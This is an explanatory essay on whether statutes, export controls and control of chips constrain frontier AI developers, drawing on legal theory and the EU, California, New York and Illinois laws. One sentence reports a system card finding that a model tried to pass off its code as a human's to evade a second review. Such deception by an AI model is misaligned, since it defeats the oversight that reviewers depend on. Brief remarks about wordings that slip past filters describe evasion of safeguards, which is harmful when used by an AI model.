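# Whether legal rules or control of compute constrain frontier AI developers

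## What it means to constrain a frontier AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Legislatures pass safety statutes backed by fines, officials license exports and issue orders, customers choose whom to buy from, and suppliers decide who gets the specialised chips that every large model needs. Any of these constrains a developer only if the developer would have acted differently without it. A company that obeys a statute is therefore not constrained by it if it would have done the same anyway. A late shipment of chips can constrain that company severely, even if no rule caused the delay.

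Few companies are frontier AI developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the computing power that five of the largest used at the end of 2025. The table gives these estimates in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns the hardware |
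|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mainly Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

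Capability does not follow this order exactly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of combined benchmark results in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside it at the top. Chinese developers are close behind. In a March 2026 ranking by human voters, reproduced in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, while Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. The revenue gap is much wider. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

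### Compute, weights and access

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, called floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP a second at the low numerical precision common in AI work. At that speed, one chip would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a round figure for a very large run, while OpenAI's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025 would need about eight hours. Real runs are slower because chips rarely reach their rated speed and a developer never gives one run the entire fleet, but the comparison shows why frontier training requires a great many chips. Some statutes set a compute threshold in FLOP, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

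A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that each set the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model.

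Running a trained model is called inference. Inference for one user takes little compute compared with training, but inference for all of a popular model's users can take a lot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half to serve users.

Most frontier developers sell inference and keep the weights. A customer sends a request through an online interface, the model runs in a data centre, and only the answer is sent back. The developer can therefore filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and so lose all of these powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

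### One model from chips to customers

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one set of weights, went through every stage at which someone might stop a model and were stopped at the last one.

A frontier AI developer first needs chips and data centres. A handful of firms design and manufacture advanced AI chips, so a refusal by one of them, or by a government that licenses their exports, can stop a project before it begins. Other companies also own virtually all the hardware Anthropic uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever possesses a chip can generally stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable or the power. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes it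 as open to cancellation. Renting compute also creates pressure to release models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing shows billions of dollars in fixed commitments for compute, while its customers can leave whenever they like. Anthropic owes the rent whether or not a model goes on sale, which makes it more expensive to hold one back.

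Anthropic next trained the model on a broad mixture of web text, private datasets and machine-generated data, then trained it further to behave as an assistant, saving "snapshots" along the way. It could have stopped at any snapshot, and the owner of the data centre could also have stopped the run. A government could have done so only if its officials knew about the run and had legal authority over it. Large runs are relatively easy to detect because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, they occupy thousands of chips in buildings that draw conspicuous amounts of power. The finished weights are far harder to monitor, because a single copy runs on comparatively little hardware and a thief or a careless employee can move it.

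Developers use a model internally before any customer sees it, and outsiders can see almost nothing of this use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release of Mythos 5, describes staff using the model to change product code and to translate the prompts for safety tests. It also reports failures, including one in which the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Sastry and colleagues had warned two years earlier that risks at this stage could exceed those of public release, because a model inside the company may be able to reach private code and its own weights. Only the developer and any company that rents it compute are well placed to intervene at this stage.

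Some outside groups helped test the model before release, including the independent evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but Anthropic still made the final assessment. It concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

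Anthropic released its Mythos-class models in stages. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first judged models of this class too dangerous for the public. An earlier version went to a small group of partners in April 2026 and later to several hundred organisations that run infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that send requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, and reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, access to both stopped after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive of the system card.

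Cloud companies also have some influence at this last stage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models through interfaces they host, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over the chips that run such services.

### Rules accepted, sanctions feared, and practical control

The parties along this route do not all affect a developer in the same way. Suppose a company called Norwick has finished a model that, in a safety test, gave novices enough help to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. A binding rule, meaning one that Norwick is legally obliged to follow whether or not anyone enforces it, forbids release until the company has added safeguards, which will take four months. Norwick's managers estimate that releasing now would earn $600 million more than waiting.

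A developer may comply because its managers accept the rule. They read the test result and postpone the launch without asking what the fine would be. Companies can also accept rules that have no legal force. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. A government spends very little when companies accept its rules, since it needs no inspectors. But this leaves interpretation to the people with the $600 million at stake, who may conclude that the test was badly designed.

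Perhaps the managers do not accept the rule and think only about the sanction, a cost that someone imposes after a breach, such as a fine, damages or lost profits. They then compare the gain with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If they put that chance at one in four, a $20 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million, and Norwick releases the model. At the same odds, the penalty would have to exceed $2.4 billion for waiting to be cheaper.

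The company that owns Norwick's servers could also refuse to run the model. This is practical control, the power to stop an activity directly by withholding something the developer needs. Norwick's managers may despise the rule and expect no fine, but they still cannot serve customers from those machines. They can look for another server company or publish the weights, which takes hardly any compute. Practical control also requires the server company to be willing to act against a customer that pays it a great deal of money. A government can supply the motive by ordering the company to cut Norwick off, and a legal rule addressed to one company then becomes practical control over another. Much of the difficulty in comparing law with compute comes from arrangements like this one.

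A threat to disconnect is different from a disconnection. While the landlord is only threatening, Norwick's managers weigh the size and likelihood of the loss, as they would with a fine. Likewise, a government directive like the one of June 2026 can halt a release within days, but it is a binding rule that takes effect because the company obeys it.

### Limiting ability and directing conduct

Practical control over compute is good at limiting what a developer is able to do, but it doesn't direct how the developer behaves within that limit. A company short of chips may train a smaller model, or it may keep the large model and cut the safety tests, which also use chips. It may also move computing capacity from research to paying customers. By contrast, a duty to publish a safety plan directs conduct without limiting what the developer is able to do.

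China is a rough example of how limited compute can slow developers without determining what they do with their models. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States. This scarcity probably holds Chinese developers back, though the two industries differ in many other ways. The Chinese company Z.ai still published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, which built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test by Epoch. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. The compute shortage may therefore have delayed Z.ai by some months, but the decision to release the weights, which matters more for misuse, was still the company's own.

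Control of compute can direct what developers do if access comes with conditions. A cloud provider might rent large clusters only to customers who complete specified tests, and Sastry and colleagues list withholding compute from violators as one way to enforce AI rules. Somebody then has to write the condition, check that customers meet it and cut off those who do not. Chips suit this kind of scheme better than data or algorithms do. *Governance Targets*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, finds that compute does well on three criteria for a point of intervention: regulators can measure it, they can influence it, and it shapes what a model can do. That is a reason to attach conditions to chips, but it does not settle what the conditions should be.

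### Judging the evidence

Three questions help to tell whether a given limit constrained a developer: did conduct change, how quickly, and who could reverse the limit?

The first is the hardest, because compliance is easy to mistake for an effect. If a statute in April 2026 had required Anthropic to keep its Mythos-class model from the public, Anthropic would have complied, but the statute would have changed nothing because the company had already decided to withhold the model. A similar problem affects the evidence on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will manage risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The deadlines may explain the added detail, but they cannot explain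 why the frameworks exist, because 12 companies had already published or updated them in 2025, when risk management was still largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Future of Life Institute also found that some of the newer versions still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

When a rule copies what a company already does, the company's compliance shows very little about whether the rule constrains it. Better evidence would be a plan that the company recorded before the limit took effect and then dropped, or a product that it withheld in one jurisdiction and sold in another. A rule that copies current practice may still constrain the company later, if competition gives it a reason to abandon the practice.

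How quickly a constraint takes effect matters because models hold the lead only briefly. On 23 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had passed both. A court judgment that takes two years will concern a model that its developer has long since replaced, although it may still influence how the company handles the next one. Withholding new chips also takes time to have an effect, because the developer keeps the chips it has and falls behind as others add more. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the amount of new computing capacity coming into use worldwide is doubling every nine months.

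A developer can undo a limit that it set for itself. Anthropic, for example, relaxed its own hold on the Mythos class after about two months, with added filters. A government directive lasts until officials withdraw it or a court strikes it down. If a compute provider refuses to rent to a developer, the developer is constrained until the provider relents or it finds other machines.

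## Theories of how states constrain powerful companies

Managers like Norwick's may treat a safety rule as a reason to wait, or only as a threat to weigh against $600 million. Philosophers of law have argued since the 1830s over which of these attitudes makes law work. More recently, scholars of the internet and of economic sanctions have studied how states put pressure on companies through the networks and suppliers they depend on. Little of this work is about AI, but each theory implies something fairly definite about how a frontier developer will behave.

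### Threats, predictions and reasons

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English legal philosopher John Austin defined a law as a kind of command. He defined a command as a wish that one party expresses to another, with the power and intention to inflict some harm if the other ignores it. Austin called this harm the sanction, and held that having a duty means being liable to it. Whether a statement is a command therefore depends on the speaker's ability and intention to inflict harm, however politely or sternly it is worded.

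Austin held that a sanction creates a duty even if it is the smallest chance of the smallest evil, and that the size and likelihood of the evil affect only how probable obedience is. A safety statute with a trivial fine is therefore still law, though it may change nothing. Without a sanction, it would be mere "counsel, or exhortation". Austin also refused to count rewards as sanctions, so a government that offers contracts to developers who test their models is persuading them rather than commanding them. A threat to withdraw a contract that a developer already has is harder to classify.

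This test is useful for AI policy because officials often describe what they want as voluntary. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators. He adds that the order forbids anyone to read it as authorising mandatory licensing. Austin would have ignored the word "voluntary" and asked what officials could and would do to a developer that declined to share its models.

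Austin also separated laws, which govern a whole class of acts, from particular commands, which govern acts that the ruler singles out. In one of his examples, a sovereign orders a stop to all corn already loaded for export. The order binds the whole community, but Austin did not count it as a law because it covers only those shipments. The June 2026 directive that halted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 looks like the corn order. An is-informed letter, with which the US Commerce Department immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, is closer to a law, since it can cover a class of future exports and Austin accepted that a law may bind a single person. Particular commands are faster to apply because officials have already decided what must stop, whereas under a general law somebody still has to work out whether the developer's conduct falls within it.

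Sixty-five years later, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes looked at the threat from the side of the person who faces it. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he argued that anyone who wants to know only the law should look at it from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares only about the material consequences. To that man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does a certain thing. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. He also sees nothing sacred in a contract, because a duty to keep it means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it.

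A developer run this way would take little notice of a safety statute until a court first applied it. Its managers would treat the fine for an unsafe release as the price of releasing. On Holmes's account of contracts, a cloud provider that finds a better-paying customer can also break its agreement with a developer and pay damages, leaving the developer with money instead of chips in the middle of a training run.

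Holmes admitted an exception. In relatively few cases, a court grants an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and will imprison or otherwise punish a defendant who does not comply, so the bad man can't simply pay and carry on. Holmes thought it unwise to build a general theory on this exception, but it may matter more than the ordinary case for frontier AI. A company that can afford Anthropic's compute bills can absorb many fines, but its executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

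Holmes offered the bad man as a way to study law and did not claim that most people think like this. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart nonetheless thought that both Austin's commands and Holmes's predictions left out something essential. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a gunman who demands a man's money. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation to. By contrast, a man who must report for military service still has an obligation to do so even if he has bribed the police and runs no risk of punishment. If "he has an obligation" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that this man has an obligation but runs no risk, and it isn't.

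Hart thought that an account of law based on threats leaves out the attitude of people who accept a rule. Somebody who watched a traffic light for long enough could predict that cars will stop when it turns red, but drivers treat red as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who drives on. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view, and expected every society to contain some people who hold it and others who obey only when they fear the consequences. As Shapiro (2006) describes the objection in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, bad-man theories wrongly assume that people follow the law solely to avoid sanctions.

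In *The Variety of Laws*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Hart contrasts the bad man with the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. Criminal law relies on such people to read the rules and apply them to themselves, and officials step in only when this fails. If developers are like the puzzled man, clear drafting constrains them more than heavy penalties do, and a vague duty wastes the goodwill of a company that was ready to comply. Hart also observed that when inflation shrinks a fine until offenders pay it cheerfully, people lose the sense that the rule is meant seriously. A developer that would have delayed a launch may go ahead after watching two rivals pay the fine and launch.

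Hart did not settle whether real companies behave this way, which is an empirical question. *The Challenge of the Bad Man* (2012) points out that Hart never claimed that anyone in an actual legal order responds to criminal prohibitions as the puzzled man does. A frontier developer is also made up of many people. Its safety researchers may accept a testing rule while its finance department treats the fine for breaking it as an expense, and the company's response then depends on who makes the decision.

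Hart's argument is stronger when applied to officials. Even if every developer were a bad man in Holmes's sense, it would be fined only if inspectors, prosecutors and judges treated its breach as a reason to act. A state cannot make all of them do so by threatening them, because someone would have to carry out those threats too. The bad man therefore has reason to watch officials closely. A developer that sees an agency lose staff or interest in enforcement learns something about its obligations in Holmes's sense, although its obligations in Hart's sense have not changed.

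Hart also imagined a society with rules of conduct but no legislature or courts. Nobody could say for certain which rules were valid or deliberately change them, and disputes over whether someone had broken one would drag on. A legal system fixes these problems with what Hart called secondary rules, which are rules about the other rules. Hart thought history suggests that the lack of an authority to declare a breach is a much more serious defect than the lack of official punishment. Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies have this defect when no outsider has authority to decide whether a company has broken one. On Hart's account, a statute that did little more than appoint someone to make that decision could be worth having even if its fines were modest.

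### Building the limit into the product

Austin, Holmes and Hart all had in mind a person who is free to break the rule. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig was more interested in cases where people lack that freedom. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999) lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", meaning the physical world or, online, the hardware and software. Courts and neighbours punish people after they misbehave, while prices and architecture constrain people as they act. Lessig gave the example of a brick wall, which physically stops people from walking through it.

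A government can use law to change the other three constraints, which are markets, social norms and the design of products. To reduce smoking, it can ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements that make smoking unfashionable, or order manufacturers to remove nicotine. For AI, legislators could similarly forbid a dangerous release, make large training runs more expensive, publish test results that would embarrass a careless developer in front of its staff and customers, or require chips and data centres that will not run certain jobs without approval.

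Lessig expected governments to favour technical controls online, because they would find it easier to regulate the few firms that write code than the millions of people who use it. One proposal was a browser setting that would identify the user as a child, so that websites could block adult material. Two companies made about 90% of browsers at the time and would have found it hard to evade a law requiring the setting. Congress had already required telephone companies to design digital networks that the police could tap, and had limited copying by digital audio recorders. By the same logic, a government would target the handful of companies that make frontier models rather than the users of AI, and would target the firms that supply the chips before either.

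Lessig conceded that government regulation of software is weaker when programmers publish their source code, because anyone can then remove a feature the government has required. The same applies to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Software is also a less reliable constraint than Lessig's comparison with physical architecture suggests. *Regulation by Software* (2005) argues that the two differ because, among other things, software can be opaque to the people it constrains and can fail suddenly. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens may work until someone finds a wording that gets past it, and then fail for everyone who learns that wording. Developers can gradually get around a chip shortage by smuggling chips, renting compute or improving their algorithms, but a single discovery rarely removes the constraint overnight.

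Lessig worried that regulation through design can restrict far more than its target and can hide the government's part in the decision. Both worries apply to compute. A cap on the chips a company may buy holds back its medical research as well as its work on cyberweapons. If officials press a cloud provider to drop a customer, the public sees an ordinary commercial dispute, and voters who dislike the outcome don't know whom to blame.

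### Intermediaries and chokepoints

Governments kept control of the internet through coercion and through local intermediaries, the companies within their borders that connect, host or pay everyone else, according to Movius's (2007) review of *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006). They rarely needed to catch the distant author of a web page. The book describes how this disappointed many people who, in the 1990s, had expected the internet to escape government altogether because a website could serve a country without having a presence there.

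In the best-known example, a French court ordered Yahoo in 2000 to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo protested that its servers were in the United States, but it had a subsidiary and assets in France, and within months it took the items down. A less familiar episode bears more directly on practical control. In 1998 Jon Postel, an engineer who had long managed the internet's addresses, asked the operators of eight of the central directory computers to take their instructions from his machine instead of the one that a US government contractor ran. They agreed, which gave him technical control of those computers. Within hours Ira Magaziner, a White House adviser, threatened him with legal and economic consequences, and Postel gave the system back.

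For AI developers, the obvious intermediaries are cloud companies, which own hardware that a government can find. This approach is weaker for countries where companies have little to lose. France could change Yahoo's behaviour because Yahoo had something to lose there, but a small country with no data centres, no chip firms and few paying customers has much less to threaten.

The United States has more means of constraining companies than most states do. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can coerce companies that have no presence on its territory, as the United States did in 2018 when it reimposed sanctions on Iran that also applied to foreign firms. In the paper's account, money, data and goods move between countries mostly through a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest of the network. A state with authority over a hub can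 watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

Farrell and Newman argue that to exploit a network hub on its territory, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions, including the legal means to make the hub's owner cooperate. In the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could, when they agreed, both demand information and expel whole countries. The United States had wider jurisdiction over the internet, where it could collect information without any ally's consent, but it could not shut other states out because it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand this.

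Advanced chips fit the theory well. Because so few firms design and make them, a government with legal authority over one of those firms can find out who is buying and forbid particular sales. The theory also implies that the government's chokepoint power is limited by the statute behind it. If a court decides that export law does not cover remote access to a chip, the government loses that part of its power even though the factories have not moved.

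Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose earlier account Farrell and Newman criticise, expected lopsided networks to even out as others built new connections. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as occurring in a "contained system", which suggests that the advantage shrinks once the target can leave. *Infrastructural power* lists six strategies that states use on the internet's points of control, including ways to leave, such as subsidising new routes around a node and building smaller nodes at home. A state that cuts off a target's supply of chips gives the target a strong reason to make its own. The state can count on keeping its advantage at most until the target succeeds, which could take many years because advanced chips are so difficult to make.

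### Companies with powers of their own

All these theories assume that the state is the stronger party. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned this in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over a digital world that they designed and that governments only partly understand. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter cut the sitting president off from his followers. States also run much of their business on these companies' services, which makes the companies awkward to punish.

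Goldsmith and Wu's 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* argued that states do. Reynolds, in a review of the same title, summarised their answer as "The guys with guns." A company can suspend a president's account, but it cannot arrest him. Its offices and data centres stand on some state's territory, its executives live within reach of the police, and its contracts are worth little without courts to enforce them.

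I would not take Anthropic's obedience in June 2026 as proof that the state always wins.

A single company complied with a single order, and force matters mainly after a government has decided to act. Companies may have more influence over that decision. Austin noticed that superiority is often mutual, since a monarch can punish any subject but fears the anger of the subjects together. A government that wants its country to lead in AI is in a similar position towards the few companies that can make this happen. According to Koonin, the president withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 executive order, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. The final order was a reduced version of that draft, and no developer had to defy the government to avoid the stricter one.

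### Can frontier developers escape ordinary regulation?

Koonin accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine, but sees three obstacles to regulating the development of more capable models. First, inspectors cannot verify what developers are doing, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. Second, countries will not hold back for long when AI brings them military and economic power. Third, too many people would oppose restraint, because oncologists, farmers and teachers would lose by it as well as developers.

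Koonin's best argument compares AI companies with banks. Regulators can supervise a bank closely because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, and it can't get any of these by moving elsewhere. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could relocate or publish its model.

This argument is more convincing for small developers than for those at the frontier. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster, and the paper suggests that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory. Frontier developers need far too many chips to fit in a bedroom or move quickly to another country, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Their need for compute constrains them much as a bank's need for a central bank constrains the bank. They could still publish their weights, but that would give away the product that pays for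 the chips.

Koonin is right that outsiders cannot tell what a large data centre is running just by seeing it. The owner knows more, and a legislature can require the owner to ask questions and keep records. But these rules apply only to companies and machines within the legislature's jurisdiction, so strict control at home may only delay the spread of a capability until a foreign developer reproduces it.

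Koonin contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments have contained fairly well for eighty years. Making one takes enriched uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants that satellites can spot, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has something to inspect. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded inspection for periods, and Koonin finds that the limits worked only where the United States and its allies were willing to put sustained pressure on particular states. Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence conclude from this history that sanctions and air strikes on enrichment plants stop countries from building bombs, and that clever lawyers would find a way round any treaty that relied on its wording.

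North Korea's history partly supports them. It expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. But force alone cannot replace the treaty system, which gives inspectors a right of entry and sets out what a country must declare, so that an undeclared plant is evidence of a breach. Without such rules, governments would have to guess which of many civilian reactors to worry about. This problem would be worse with chips, because nearly all of their uses are harmless.

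### A licence needs a guard, and a guard needs a licence

Export controls on chips show how hard it is to separate legal rules from control of compute. The law requires a company to get a government licence before it sends listed chips to foreign persons, but the seller is still physically able to ship them without one. Its managers obey because they accept the rule, as Hart stressed, or because they fear the penalty, as Holmes did. The government now needs obedience from the supplier instead of the developer. This can be an advantage when there are only a few suppliers and they have large assets within the government's reach, but a supplier that loses sales also has a motive to look for loopholes.

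Even a cloud company that cuts off an AI developer on its own initiative relies on law. Lessig noted that markets rest on property and contract law. The company can lock the developer out of its machines because the police and courts will side with the company if the developer's engineers try to get back in.

Court orders are weak when nobody can physically enforce them. A judge who orders a developer to withdraw a model depends on the developer's engineers to shut it down. If they refuse, the judge can fine the company, jail its executives or order the data centre's owner to act. Ultimately, somebody must be able to enter a building and disconnect a machine. Holmes recalled the naturalist Louis Agassiz's remark that Germans would revolt if the price of a glass of beer rose by two cents, and said a statute imposing that increase would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it. An order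 to delete model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded would be similarly unenforceable.

The table sets out who has to act for each kind of limit to work.

| Limit | Legal basis | Who carries it out | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for an unsafe release | Safety statute | Regulators and courts | After the release |
| Injunction against a model | Court order | The developer, under threat of punishment | Before any further use |
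| Chip export licence | Export law | The seller and customs officers | Before delivery |
| Cloud provider's refusal | Property and contract law | The provider's engineers | Before or during use |
| Shortage of chips | None | Nobody | Before delivery |

Only the shortage constrains developers without a legal rule, and no government can direct it at a chosen developer. A fine comes after the act, while an injunction, a licence or a disconnection can prevent it. This difference, shown in the last column, is more useful than the one between law and compute.

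Who benefits from delay depends on whether the state punishes breaches afterwards or requires approval in advance. To punish a developer, officials must discover the breach, prove it and collect the money, and the developer keeps selling its model in the meantime. Under a licensing rule, the developer can't release the model until officials approve it. Understaffing slows both processes, so it weakens punishment and makes licensing more restrictive, whatever the officials intend.

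The two approaches also need different evidence. A court that imposes a fine can look at what the model did, but officials who refuse a licence have to forecast what a developer would do with chips it has never had. They will sometimes be wrong, and their mistakes are hard to detect because nobody sees the work that a wrongly refused sale would have made possible. A wrongly approved sale, by contrast, may end in a visible disaster.

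## What the frontier AI statutes require

European and American laws on frontier AI require developers to assess certain dangers, write down how they will manage them and report serious incidents. These laws rely more on fines than on licensing, so a developer can release a model without official approval. China, by contrast, reviews AI services before they open to the public.

The table compares the four Western statutes. In December 2026 only the duties in the European Union and California have taken effect.

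| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California |
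| Deadline for incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Routine outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates many kinds of AI and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The chapter's duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies based outside the EU count as providers if they put a model on the European market, including by offering it through an online interface. The Act therefore applies to an American developer that offers its model in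 the EU, even if its servers are in the United States.

Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of what it trained the model on, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Further duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others of equivalent impact. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* explains that these providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for systemic risk or of learning that it will, so a developer may have to report a model that it is still training. They must also evaluate the model, according to Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The rest of that article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires them to assess and mitigate systemic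 risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these companies) and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The Act does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. Signing is voluntary. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI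 models*, a company that neither signs nor follows an official European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

Once a company's turnover passes €500 million, 3% of it exceeds €15 million and becomes the maximum fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, officials must consider a company's commitments under the Code when they set the fine, which gives companies a reason to sign it. The powers to fine companies, inspect models and restrict access to those models took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

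A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the main changes as later deadlines for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, along with some new prohibitions. The amended text keeps the 10²⁵ threshold and the 3% fine.

### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or very costly damage. SB 53's findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but the law imposes no general duty to take it.

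The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, even if more than 50 of them die.

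A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels they would consider dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

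A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the dangers of using models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Internal use is the stage of a model's life that outsiders can see least. The developer must give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and may not punish them for taking serious ones to the authorities.

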